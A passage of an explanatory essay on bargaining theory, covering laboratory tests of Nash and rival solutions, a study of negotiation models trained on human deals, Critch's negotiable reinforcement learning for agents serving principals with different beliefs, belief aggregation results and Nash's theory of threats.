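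The 60-cent cap works like the ban on robots at night in Alice's building. It doesn't affect Nash's solution, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would cut the capped player's share to 37.5 cents, and no pair agreed to a split like that. The results with chips, however, contradicted Nash's solution. If money is utility, doubling the value of one player's chips only changes that player's units, so scale invariance requires each player to get 30 chips.

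The sums were tiny, and it is awkward to refuse someone an even split to their face. Roth and Malouf thought the social setting probably mattered more to the students than the money did. *Nash Bargaining*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, reports another objection from game theorists. In Nash's theory, bargainers differ only in their utility functions, so an experiment that gives everyone the same utility function isn't a fair test of the theory.

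### Paying people in lottery tickets

In 1979, Roth and Malouf found a way to know players' utilities without assuming anything about their attitude to risk. They had two players divide 100 lottery tickets. A player with 40 tickets had a 40 per cent chance of winning a cash prize and otherwise won nothing. If the players failed to agree before time ran out, neither won anything.

Each player can therefore end up with only two outcomes, the prize or nothing. If we assign these utilities of 1 and 0, 40 tickets have a utility of exactly 0.4, because utility is defined by choices among such gambles. As Roth (1986) explains in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*, risk aversion only shows up in trade-offs among three or more outcomes. For example, if Bob could get only all of the robot's time or none of it, his dislike of risk would not affect his choices.

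The problem is symmetric when measured in tickets, so Nash's solution gives each player 50. This holds even if one player's prize is three times as large, since that changes only the units of utility. It also shouldn't matter whether the players know each other's prizes, because the tickets alone determine their utilities.

The players negotiated anonymously through computer terminals. In 11 pairs, both players knew both prizes, while in the other eight, each player knew only their own. When both prizes were $1 and neither player's tickets were capped, the average division was even in both groups. The experimenters then offered one player $1.25 and the other $3.75. Players who knew only their own prize still split the tickets almost evenly. When players knew both prizes, the one with the smaller prize got about 35 more tickets than the other on average, a split of roughly 67 to 33.

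A 75 to 25 division of the tickets would have given both players the same expected winnings, so the average agreement fell between equal tickets and equal expected money. Roth reports that agreements tended to cluster around these two focal points rather than around the average.

### Equal shares of what?

The results from the group that didn't know each other's prizes seem to support Nash's solution. But those players might have been evenly splitting whatever they were bargaining over, without regard to anyone's utility. Roth and Malouf designed their 1982 experiment to distinguish between these explanations.

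Players divided chips that they could exchange for cash. In some games, each chip for player 2 used up as much of the total as two chips for player 1, so player 1 could get at most 150 chips and player 2 at most 75. If utility is proportional to money, a reasonable assumption for such small sums, Nash's solution gives each player half of their maximum: 75 chips for player 1 and 37.5 for player 2.

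Players who didn't know what the other side's chips were worth split the chips almost evenly, at close to 50 each. The average gap between them was between 2 and 7 chips, depending on the game, while Nash's solution predicts a gap of 37.5. The earlier even splits of lottery tickets are therefore weak evidence for Nash's solution, because players also split evenly when it predicts an uneven split.

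When both players knew that player 2 earned 3 cents per chip and player 1 only 1 cent, agreements moved towards equal money. Of the 41 agreements that used all the chips, 37 lay between an equal split of chips and an equal split of money.

Across all conditions, the players failed to agree in only seven of 184 games (4 per cent), and about 93 per cent of the agreements were Pareto-optimal. However, when there is only one thing to divide, a pair can reach a Pareto-optimal agreement just by handing out all of it. This is harder when the parties have to discover which goods each of them values more.

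The players favored equality, but few gave up gains to preserve it, which the egalitarian solution can require. Roth and Malouf report a game in which one player could get at most 60 tickets, the other could get at most 30, and both could get their maximum at once. Only one of 19 pairs settled on 30 each, and 17 took the full 60 and 30.

In another game, the players shared at most 90 tickets and one of them could have no more than 40. Ten of 19 pairs chose 50 and 40, the most equal split that used every ticket. Four pairs failed to agree. Nash's solution is also 50 and 40, while Kalai–Smorodinsky would give about 62 and 28. This is some evidence for Nash over Kalai–Smorodinsky, but players who wanted the most equal split without waste would also have chosen 50 and 40.

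### Who knew what, and how often talks failed

In the 1979 experiment, either both players knew each other's prize or neither did, so it was unclear whose knowledge mattered. *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Murnighan, 1982) tested this by varying who knew both prizes, which were $20 for one player and $5 for the other.

They also varied whether this was common knowledge, meaning that both players knew who had been told what, knew that the other knew it, and so on. In half the conditions, both players read the same instructions about who would be told what. In the other half, the instructions said only that the other player might or might not know both prizes.

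The terms depended on whether the $5 player knew both prizes, and little on whether the $20 player did. Agreements clustered around 50 tickets each when the $5 player didn't know both prizes. When the $5 player knew them, a second cluster appeared at 80 tickets for the $5 player and 20 for the $20 player, which gives each an expected $4.

The lecture slides give the percentage of games that ended without agreement:

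| Who knew both prizes | Common knowledge | Not common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

Talks failed most often when only the $5 player knew both prizes and wasn't sure whether the $20 player did too. If the $20 player doubted that the other prize was so small, the $5 player couldn't tell whether the doubt was honest or a bargaining ploy.

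The $5 players who knew both prizes got better terms when they reached a deal. But in the conditions without common knowledge, they reached fewer deals. Roth found that the two effects cancelled out, so on average these players would have done no better by behaving like players who knew only their own prize. He takes this as a sign that the players weighed the odds sensibly and that irrational stubbornness doesn't explain the failures to agree.

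These failures are a problem for Nash's solution and Rubinstein's alternating-offers model. Crawford (2013), in *Behavioural Economics*, points out that the players knew everything these theories require them to know, yet between 8 and 33 per cent of games left every player with nothing.

One explanation is that the players couldn't coordinate on a single focal point. Suppose each player decides in advance whether to hold out for their preferred division or accept the other's. The $5 player demands either 80 tickets or 50, and the $20 player demands either 50 or 20. If they demand 80 and 50, they get nothing.

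The $20 player can secure 20 tickets by giving way, and does equally well on average by holding out for 50 if the $5 player gives way 40 per cent of the time. The $5 player can secure 50 tickets by giving way, and does equally well on average by holding out for 80 if the $20 player gives way 62.5 per cent of the time. At these rates, neither player can gain by changing strategy, and both hold out in 0.6 × 0.375 = 22.5 per cent of games.

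Roth proposed an explanation of this kind, and 22.5 per cent is in the right range for the conditions in which the $5 player knew both prizes. But the calculation doesn't explain why common knowledge made such a difference, or why some pairs failed to agree when neither player knew both prizes and an even split of the tickets was the only obvious focal point.

The timing of agreements was also odd. Experimenters have found that most agreements come just before time runs out, a pattern the slides describe as a "deadline effect". In Rubinstein's model, the parties agree in the first round because delay makes a deal worth less to them. In these experiments, delay had no penalty until the deadline, so the late agreements don't directly contradict the model, but they suggest that players used the time to see who would give way.

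### Why knowing about money matters

An obvious explanation is that only a player who knows both prizes can argue for equal winnings.

Roth, Malouf and Murnighan tested this in 1981 with prizes stated in chips. In one condition, each player knew how many chips the other's prize contained but not what those chips were worth. Players could therefore argue for equal chips just as other players had argued for equal money. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reports that the experimenters expected the player with fewer chips to get more tickets. Instead, the players split the tickets about evenly, and only information about money changed the agreements.

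Crawford summarises these results as a ranking of fairness norms. Players tried to equalise money if they both had the information to do so. If not, they tried to equalise lottery tickets, and failing that, chips. No theory based only on the available moves and payoffs can produce this ranking, because "money" and "chips" are interchangeable labels in such a theory.

Players also used the norms strategically, so a desire to be fair doesn't fully explain their behavior. In some games Crawford describes, both players knew that only the $20 player had seen both prizes. That player could reveal the $20 prize but usually refused, which left an even split of the tickets as the only norm both could apply. Many $5 players complained that they were probably being cheated, but most accepted 50 tickets anyway. Crawford's explanation is that they feared ending up with no deal if they held out for a division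 the other side had no reason to expect.

If norms work by helping each side predict what the other will accept, experience should have the same effect. Roth and Schoumaker tested this by having people play 25 games with prizes of $10 and $40. In the first 15, players thought they were facing other people, but some were facing a computer. In one group, the computer's play got the $10 players used to receiving about 80 per cent of the tickets. In another, it got players with either prize used to an even split. The players then played ten games against real people, who could see their recent results.

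The two groups kept getting different payoffs, although the prizes and rules were identical. Alice and Bob could likewise divide the robot's time differently depending on what each was used to getting, even if their utilities and fallback stayed the same.

Roth also describes three studies that tested whether disliking risk puts a player at a disadvantage, as it does Bob under Nash's solution. The experimenters first measured the players' attitudes to risk by having them choose between sure payments and gambles, such as $5 for certain or a lottery that paid $16 or $4. They then matched more cautious players against less cautious ones.

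Nash's solution predicts that caution hurts a player if failing to agree is the worst outcome, but helps if an agreement could leave the player worse off than no agreement. The results moved in the predicted direction, but for prizes of this size, the effect was smaller than some of the focal-point effects, which the theory doesn't predict. All the prizes were worth far less than a robot, and larger stakes might change this result.

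### A recent test of the axioms

Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, tested the axioms one by one in negotiations without fixed rules about who proposes when. Their data supported Pareto optimality, symmetry, independence of irrelevant alternatives, and monotonicity, which Kalai and Smorodinsky used in place of independence. Scale invariance failed, as it had in Nydegger and Owen's experiment about 45 years earlier.

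A significant fraction of agreements also violated individual rationality, the requirement that nobody accept less than their fallback. These people split the payoff equally even when their circumstances were very unequal and one side would have done better by refusing. Alice would be doing the same if she accepted an even split when she could borrow a neighbour's robot 60 per cent of the time.

Some of these equal splits also gave a party less than the average of its best and worst possible outcomes. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions never do this, and both predicted the laboratory agreements poorly. An earlier version of the study, *On the empirical validity of axioms in unconstrained bargaining* (2017), found that the egalitarian solution was the most common agreement.

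This fits the earlier experiments well. People who can see each other's payoffs in dollars compare them, so a forecast of what they will do has to include that comparison, whether or not it is justified in theory.

### AI models trained on human deals

An AI system that learns to negotiate from records of human bargaining may pick up the bargainers' habits. Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, trained models on two collections of negotiations between people. In CaSiNo, pairs divided food, water and firewood for a camping trip. In Deal or No Deal, pairs divided books, hats and balls without knowing how much the other side valued each item.

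Each model takes a few numbers about the two parties, such as their fallbacks and priorities, and produces a pair of utilities in a single attempt. The models don't exchange offers or messages, so the study doesn't show how AI agents would bargain with each other. It measures "Nash efficiency", which is the average product of gains in the model's proposals divided by the average product under Nash's solution.

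Singh and colleagues used a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and gradually removes the noise. In the last steps, their version also pushes the numbers towards a higher product of gains and away from any result below a party's fallback. They compared it with the same model without the push, and with simpler models that just imitate the data.

| Data | Best imitation model | Diffusion model without the push | With the push |
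|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated problems | 40% | 24% | 99% |
| CaSiNo | 0.03% | 6% | 54% |
| Deal or No Deal | 68% | 67% | 89% |

Singh and colleagues think the imitation models did poorly because the people in the data tend to accept early deals well short of the frontier. That is plausible when there are several goods to trade, but the study scores the models' proposals, not the human deals. It also excludes negotiations that ended without a deal, so it doesn't show how often negotiators failed to agree.

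The CaSiNo figure is too low to be a believable measure of how people did. One of the imitation models learned to predict the average human result, and it scored 0.03 per cent. If the two sides did equally well and the fallback was zero, each would have got only about 1 per cent of the highest possible utility. People who had agreed on how to share camping supplies surely did better than that, so the low score may come from how the researchers scaled the data or fitted the models.

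The benchmark is also questionable. For both sets of human data, the scores of the model with the push imply a product of 0.5 for Nash's solution, which is correct if the frontier is a quarter circle of radius 1 and the fallback is zero. The researchers seem to have used this curve for every pair, regardless of which items the pair had to divide. They also chose the settings for the push by trying many combinations on the test data, which probably makes the results look better than they are.

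The comparison on computer-generated problems is still informative because the researchers knew the real frontier and fallbacks. A model that only imitates past deals can miss most of the available gains, while one that aims for Nash's solution can recover nearly all of them. This supports using Nash's solution as a benchmark for an artificial negotiator, even though it often fails to predict what people do.

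The benchmark works only if the engineer knows each party's fallback and priorities. A robot trained on human deals might learn to split its time evenly and offer Alice half, even when she could get 60 per cent from her neighbour. Comparing the offer with Nash's solution would reveal the mistake only if the engineer knew about the neighbour.

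## How should a shared agent act when its principals also disagree about facts?

In the examples so far, Alice and Bob wanted different things from the robot but agreed on what each plan would lead to. Principals often disagree about that too. Two firms in a joint venture may have different sales forecasts, and an agent that works for both has to act on some view of the market.

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, showed that when principals disagree about facts, a Pareto-optimal agent must shift weight towards whichever principal thought each new observation more likely, rather than keep the weights fixed. Critch and Russell restated the result in the same year, and Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested it on a small simulated agent in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*.

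The name *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* is slightly misleading. Reinforcement learning usually means learning from rewards by trial and error, but this agent calculates its policy from models that the principals supply. A referee made this complaint in the published reviews of the 2018 paper, which was accepted at NIPS, a machine-learning conference.

Critch wanted to make shared ownership of AI systems more attractive than competition between separate systems. MIRI's *New paper* (2017), an announcement from the research institute where Critch worked, explains why. If it is hard to align a superintelligence with anyone's values, rival developers should care much more about avoiding a misaligned one than about whose values an aligned one has. But they may still race if they can't agree on a joint policy that each prefers to racing.

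### A bet on the colour of a cake

Suppose the robot is about to see a cake. It can give the whole cake to Alice, give it all to Bob, or cut it in half. Each gets a utility of 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from all of it. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90 per cent sure it will be red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure it will be green.

An even split is worth 20 to each. The robot could instead give the cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27, and Bob also expects 27, so both prefer this bet to the even split.

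| If the cake is red | If it is green | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Split | 20 | 20 |
| All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| All to Alice | Split | 29 | 18 |
| Split | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |
| All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |

The even split is the only policy in the table that is not Pareto-optimal.

A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the bet, because it divides a red cake the same way as a green one. Let Alice's weight be r and Bob's 1−r. The robot has seen the colour by the time it cuts the cake, so neither person's forecast affects its choice. Giving Alice the whole cake is worth 30r, giving it to Bob is worth 30(1−r), and splitting it is worth 20. The robot therefore gives everything to Bob if r is below 1/3, splits the cake if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives everything to Alice if r is above 2/3.

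When r is exactly 1/3, the robot is indifferent between splitting the cake and giving it to Bob, so it could let the colour break the tie. But Alice would never get more than half the cake, so she could not expect more than 20. Bob has the same problem at 2/3. No fixed r gives both of them 27.

### The decision as each principal sees it

To state the general result, Critch describes each principal's outlook as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a standard model of an agent that acts step by step in a world it can't fully see. Principal j's version contains:

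- the states the world could be in, the actions the agent can take, the observations it can make, and the number of steps n;
- the probability Pⱼ that one state follows another after a given action;
- the probability Pⱼ of each observation in each state;
- a utility function Uⱼ over whole sequences of states.

Alice's and Bob's versions must have the same actions, observations and number of steps, or no single policy would make sense in both. Everything else can differ, even what exists in each version.

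A policy gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything the agent has seen and done so far. Each principal judges a policy by their own expected utility, calculated with their own probabilities. Whether a policy is Pareto-optimal therefore depends on Alice's expected utility under her beliefs and Bob's under his.

### Where the shifting weights come from

With policies judged this way, every Pareto-optimal policy still maximises some weighted sum of the principals' expected utilities:

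w_A E_A[U_A] + w_B E_B[U_B], where w_A + w_B = 1.

The subscripts on the expectations matter, because Alice's and Bob's expectations now come from different probabilities.

Critch turns the two decision problems into one imaginary problem, in which someone tosses a weighted coin before switching the robot on. With probability w_A, the world works as Alice believes and the robot's job is to serve Alice. With probability w_B, the world works as Bob believes and the job is to serve Bob. The robot never sees how the coin lands. Its expected utility in this problem equals the weighted sum above, so a policy that is optimal for the problem also maximises that sum.

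An agent facing a single decision problem learns from what it observes. Here, each observation is evidence about how the coin landed. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it landed on Alice's side is proportional to w_A multiplied by the probability that Alice gave to everything the robot has observed. At each step, the robot therefore chooses the action that maximises

w_A × P_A(observations) × E_A[U_A | history, action] + w_B × P_B(observations) × E_B[U_B | history, action].

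This is the main theorem. The probabilities are conditional on the robot's past actions, so a principal gains no weight by correctly guessing what the robot will do. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, each observation multiplies both weights by the same number, so the ratio between the weights stays fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

In the cake example, suppose Alice and Bob start with equal weights. When the robot sees a red cake, it multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1. Scaled to add up to 1, their weights are now 0.9 and 0.1, so giving Alice the whole cake is worth 27, splitting it is worth 20, and giving it all to Bob is worth 3.

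If Alice and Bob were each only 60 per cent confident, giving the winner the whole cake would be worth 18 to each of them, less than the 20 from getting half, so the robot would split the cake. In general, the bet is worth 30p at confidence p, so the robot makes it only if p is above 2/3. Each side has to think it is more than twice as likely to win as to lose, because the second half of a cake adds only 10 to its utility, while losing the first half takes away 20.

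The formula also requires the robot to judge each principal's interests by that principal's own beliefs. Suppose Alice wants tomatoes and believes that seaweed makes them grow, while Bob thinks seaweed is useless. When the robot estimates how much an hour of spreading seaweed would help Alice, it uses her opinion of seaweed, not Bob's. But it updates the opinion it uses for her as evidence comes in, so it may stop spreading seaweed if the tomatoes die.

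Critch mentions a stranger reading of the theorem, in which the imaginary coin decides both how the world works and whose wishes are the right ones to serve. The robot then behaves as if it could learn what is right by observing the world, as many people feel they can. Critch suggests that someone who implicitly mixes several outlooks might feel, as the weights shift, that they are discovering the answer to a moral question. But the coin is only a device for the proof, and seeing that the cake is red gives no evidence that Alice deserves it.

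### How quickly one side can lose its weight

Small disagreements can have a large cumulative effect. Suppose the robot checks each day whether it has rained. Alice thinks it rains on 60 per cent of days, Bob thinks 50 per cent, and both treat the days as independent. Each rainy day multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each dry day multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

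If Alice is right, the logarithm of the ratio rises on average by

0.6 ln(1.2) + 0.4 ln(0.8) ≈ 0.020

a day. Weight odds of 100 to 1 correspond to a rise of ln(100) ≈ 4.6, which takes about 230 days on average.

Suppose the robot also redivides its time each day, starting from equal weights. Bob gets a quarter of the time at first, but only about two seconds a day once the odds against him reach 100 to 1. He agreed to this arrangement because he expected Alice to lose out instead, about as quickly.

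Luck can also determine whom the robot favours. If it really rains on 55 per cent of days, Alice and Bob are about equally wrong, but after 230 days, ordinary variation in the weather could easily have shifted the odds by a factor of 20 towards one of them. The robot would then serve that person almost exclusively for some time, even though neither is a meaningfully better forecaster.

### The frozen lake experiment

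Desai and colleagues built an agent of this kind and put it in FrozenLake, a grid world from the OpenAI Gym collection of test environments. The agent moves north, south, east or west towards a goal. Principal 1 wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed every move would work as intended. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ice was slippery, so that each move had a 20 per cent chance of taking the agent to the wrong neighbouring square.

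The agent followed a policy computed using 331 sample points for its beliefs, in a world without slipping. It first headed for goal 2. Principal 1 believed each move was certain to succeed, while Principal 2 believed it had an 80 per cent chance, so each success multiplied the ratio of their weights by 1.25 in Principal 1's favour. After eight successful moves, the ratio had grown about sixfold. At frame 9, the agent turned round and went to goal 1.

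In the slippery world, the first move failed. Principal 1 had given that no chance of happening, so its weight fell to zero and could never recover, and the agent went to goal 2. Under this scheme, any principal who claims to be certain risks losing all its weight in this way. If Principal 1 had allowed a 1 per cent chance of slipping, the same failure would have cut its relative weight by a factor of 20, and it could have recovered.

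Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing principal would expect at each point in the two runs. They simulated the rest of the journey 100 times from each position, using the loser's model of the world. Principal 2 expected a good result until the agent turned away at frame 9, when Principal 2's expectations dropped sharply. Principal 1 stopped expecting a good result at the first slip.

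The agent did what the theorem requires, which suggests the code works but doesn't test the theorem's assumptions. The principals were two sets of numbers rather than people who could object. As a NIPS referee pointed out, the agent could also see its exact location, so the experiment didn't test the partial observability that the framework was meant to handle.

### The starting weights

The theorem doesn't say what w_A and w_B should be at the start, so the parties still have to bargain over them.

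Nash's solution could settle the matter. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing one day of the robot's time and can make the division depend on whether it rains. Alice again thinks that rain is 60 per cent likely, and Bob thinks 50 per cent. Without a bet, Nash's solution gives Alice a utility of 0.667 and Bob 0.577, as before. With a bet, it gives Alice seven ninths of the day if it rains and half if it doesn't. Her expected utility is still 0.667, while Bob's rises to 0.589.

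They have to choose new starting weights to get this result. If they kept the old ones, 1.5 for Alice and 1.73 for Bob, and let the robot shift them after seeing the weather, Bob would expect 0.601 but Alice would expect only 0.653. That policy is also Pareto-optimal, but Alice would rather not bet at all. Switching on updating in a robot that already has fixed weights therefore won't necessarily benefit both owners.

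Choosing weights doesn't always determine a single agreement. In the cake example, the robot makes the 27–27 bet for any starting weights between 4.5 to 1 in Alice's favour and 4.5 to 1 in Bob's. If Alice has a fallback worth 28, she will refuse that bet. At exactly 4.5 to 1 in her favour, the robot is indifferent between the bet and the policy that gives Alice 29 and Bob 18. Tossing a coin between the two would give her 28 and Bob 22.5, but the weights give the robot no reason to toss it. Critch lists this as an open problem and suggests altering the utility functions slightly so that the frontier is curved and each point on it has its own weights.

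### Agreement for opposite reasons

Alice and Bob both want to bet on the cake, but only because each thinks the other is wrong. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases like this, where people have the same preference between two options but conflicting reasons for it.

Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-growing neighbour. Some people in the poor country want the bridge because they dislike their old way of life and expect the bridge to end it. The rest love the old way of life, and want the bridge because they think it will bring a little convenience and change nothing else. An international organisation is willing to pay for the bridge if everyone agrees. Everyone does, but Mongin thinks this gives the organisation no reason to build it.

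He argues that a bare preference doesn't give anyone else a reason to act. An outside observer who wants to respect people's judgement has to look at why they prefer what they do. In a case of spurious unanimity, those reasons conflict, and the observer has no principle for choosing between them. The vote therefore doesn't settle the question, but that doesn't oblige the observer to oppose the bridge.

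It isn't rare for people to agree on a choice for opposite reasons. Suppose two people assign different probabilities to some event and have opposite preferences between some pair of outcomes. Mongin shows that, under the standard axioms for choice under uncertainty, they will agree in this way on infinitely many pairs of options.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen considering a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to dying, so he will fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above five sixths, or about 83 per cent. Each thinks his chance is 85 per cent, so both prefer to fight, even though they can't both be right and one of them will die.

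The cake bet has the same structure. Together, Alice and Bob expect 54 units of utility from a cake that can provide at most 40, and the bet provides only 30, whatever the colour. Adding their utilities assumes a common unit, but the point holds without adding them. No single probability makes the bet better than an even split for both, because Alice does better only if the chance of a red cake is above 2/3, and Bob only if it is below 1/3.

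Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, turn this into a test. They count one option as an improvement on another only if everyone prefers it and there is some single belief under which everyone would still prefer it. Trade based on different tastes passes, because tastes can't be mistaken, but the cake bet fails because no single belief would make both sides want it.

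### Can a group have one set of beliefs?

An alternative is to give the robot a single set of beliefs and a single utility function, each built from Alice's and Bob's, but *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) proved that this is incompatible with Pareto optimality. The proof assumes that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, that its values depend only on their values, and that it adopts any belief they all share. Under these assumptions, the group's decisions can always be Pareto-optimal only if it takes its beliefs from one member and ignores everyone else's.

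The negotiable agent avoids this result by giving up the separation between beliefs and values. Its imaginary coin ties Alice's wishes to her own beliefs and Bob's to his, so the agent never forms a single view of the seaweed to apply to everyone's interests.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler keep the group's probabilities separate from its utilities and weaken the Pareto condition by applying it only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of every outcome. If all members are indifferent between two such options, the group must be indifferent too. They prove that a group meets this condition exactly when its utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted sum of the members' probabilities.

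Surprisingly, a condition about options on which people's beliefs agree also determines what the group believes when they disagree. The proof starts with an event that everyone considers 50 per cent likely. Everyone is indifferent between winning a prize if the event happens and winning the same prize if it doesn't, so the group must be indifferent too, which means it must also consider the event 50 per cent likely. The rest of the proof extends this to all events.

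A robot that followed this rule with equal weights would put the chance that the cake was red at 50%. It would value the bet at 15 for each owner and the even split at 20, so it would split the cake, even though both owners had asked it not to. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men agreed, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

Averaging beliefs can give inconsistent results when the robot learns something, because the answer depends on whether it averages before or after updating. Suppose Alice gives some hypothesis a 90 per cent chance and Bob gives it 10 per cent, so the average is 50. The robot then sees evidence that is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true. Updating the average gives 80 per cent. But if Alice and Bob first update their own beliefs, to about 97 and 31 per cent, the average is 64.

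*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows that a group that also wants to update by Bayes' rule must combine values by a weighted sum but beliefs by a weighted geometric mean. With equal weights, the robot would multiply Alice's odds by Bob's and take the square root. That gives 80 per cent whether the robot combines their beliefs before or after updating.

An ordinary average also gives 80 per cent if the robot shifts its weights towards whoever predicted the evidence better, as the negotiable agent does. The robot could therefore compromise by shifting the weights on its owners' *beliefs* and leaving the weights on their *wishes* alone. It would then rely more on Alice's forecasts if she kept being right about the weather, without doing more of her chores. But Alice and Bob would lose the chance to bet through the robot, which they both wanted beforehand. That loss matters only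 if the expected gains from betting were worth having.

Economists have also tried letting a group hold several beliefs at once. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014) trace the impossibility result to spurious unanimity and note that restricting the Pareto condition removes the impossibility. In *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016), society's set of beliefs contains only weighted averages of its members' beliefs, so society is no more uncertain than their disagreement makes it. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) proposes a new condition that applies only when people have the same tastes over the relevant outcomes.

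A set of beliefs works well for the cake. If the robot gives both owners' utilities equal weight, every probability between 10 and 90 per cent favours the even split. The set doesn't help much with the seaweed, because some beliefs in it favour spreading the seaweed and others don't, so the robot would need a further rule for acting when its beliefs favour different actions.

The best defence of the negotiable agent is that Alice and Bob own the robot, each knows what the other believes, and they could bet on the cake without it. A robot that refused to carry out their deal would be putting its own judgement above theirs. This defence seems right for a cake, but it is much less convincing for two governments that share a powerful AI system, since many of the people who would bear the loss never agreed to the bet.

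### The loser's reason to back out

Bob expects 27 before the robot sees the cake. When the cake turns out to be red, he gets nothing, whereas an even split would have given him 20. He now has a strong incentive to unplug the robot, contest the contract or claim that the lighting was bad. Critch and Russell accept that the bet makes an agreement more attractive only if the parties will still honour it after one of them has lost.

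The usual reply is that the owners can commit to a policy in advance. If both can verify beforehand that neither can change the robot's policy alone, Bob's later regret makes no difference. But a robot that nobody can switch off has other drawbacks, and states can break treaties.

Another reply is to limit what each side can lose. In the bet on the rain, Bob gets 22 per cent of the robot's time if it rains and half if it doesn't. If he could walk out after seeing the rain and borrow a neighbour's robot for a quarter of the time, he would. The parties could instead promise him at least 25 per cent. If Alice gets 75 per cent of the time when it rains and 54 per cent when it doesn't, her expected utility is still 0.667, and Bob's is less than 0.001 lower than under the original bet.

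The floor preserves nearly all of the benefit here because the bet was small, but it would matter much more over hundreds of days. Once Bob's share had fallen to the floor, he would have nothing left to stake on the weather, and the robot could no longer follow the theorem. Some of the gains that Alice and Bob expected at the start depend on the loser being able to lose almost everything.

People may also dislike the result for reasons unrelated to their fallback. One of the NIPS referees doubted that human principals would agree to the scheme or feel good about it, because people often choose a fairer outcome over a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else. The bargaining experiments of the 1980s only partially support this, since few players gave up available gains for equality. But no player in those experiments had a machine give their share away because they had been wrong about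 a fact, such as the weather.

### What the parties know about each other

The theorem makes the demanding assumption that Alice and Bob have common knowledge of each other's beliefs when they create the robot. Each has already heard what the other thinks and decided not to change their mind any further. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Any remaining disagreement must therefore come from different priors, not from different information alone.

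Real disagreements often come from different information. If Bob expects the cake to be green because he saw it in the bakery, Alice should change her mind rather than bet against him.

Mongin uses an urn to show how badly private information can mislead someone who only combines opinions. Say 5 per cent of the balls in the urn are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it without showing the other, and put it back. An observer asks each of them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who has drawn a white ball will answer 5 per cent, because the number is even only if the other person drew a white ball too. If both answer 5 per cent, any average of their answers is also 5 per cent. But the observer can work out from these answers that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even.

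If the two people heard each other's answers, they would work this out as well, and the problem would disappear. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) similarly criticizes the restricted Pareto condition, which can require a group to act against what all its members would prefer if they pooled their information. A planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the condition would already know enough to pool that information.

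A robot that took Alice's and Bob's beliefs as given would mistake what Bob saw at the bakery for forecasting skill and reward him with cake. Critch thinks the parties should be able to trade instead. For example, Alice might accept a lower starting weight if Bob tells her what he saw. Each party could state what they would believe given the other's beliefs, and the robot could look for a pair of beliefs consistent with both statements. But there may be several such pairs, and Critch offers no way to choose between them.

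The robot also has to find out what its principals believe. The referees noted that few people could give a probability for everything a household robot might observe. A principal might also lie about these probabilities to gain more weight in the robot's decisions. One referee thought that rewarding accurate predictions removes the incentive to lie, but Critch considers honest reporting an unsolved problem.

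Finally, the theorem assumes that only the robot acts once it is running. Real owners can act too, and if the robot gives the cake to whoever predicted its colour, the easiest way to be right is to control what the robot sees. Bob could do this with green food colouring. Alice could protect herself by including Bob's tampering in her own model, but then she would no longer be 90 per cent sure of seeing red and might refuse to bet. Critch and Russell leave active principals to future work. Until that problem is solved, a shared agent can safely settle bets only on things that neither side can influence, such as the weather, and there may be few of those for a system shared by two governments.

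## What does a party gain by being able to threaten?

Alice runs a business that earns her $10,000. Bob has no part in it, but he could harass her customers, which would cost her $6,000 and him $1,000. If harassment were impossible, they would have nothing to bargain over, so Alice would keep her $10,000 and Bob would get nothing.

In 1953, Nash extended his theory to cases in which the parties choose the fallback themselves. Each side first commits to what it will do if talks fail, in a way that it cannot change later and that others can verify. The two plans determine the disagreement point, and the parties then settle on Nash's solution for that point.

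If Bob commits to harassing Alice unless she pays him, the fallback is (4, −1). Their payoffs would then total 3, compared with 10 if he leaves her alone, so an agreement saves 7. Each gains half of that, which gives Alice 7.5 and Bob 2.5. Bob doesn't harass Alice, but she pays him 2.5.

To threaten is to declare that, unless the other side concedes, you will do something harmful that you would not otherwise do. When the parties can pay each other, each gets half the total plus half the difference between their own fallback and the other side's. Bob's threat to harass Alice lowers her fallback by 6 and his own by 1, so he gains half the difference, or 2.5. If harassing her lowered his own fallback by 6 or more, he would gain nothing from the threat.

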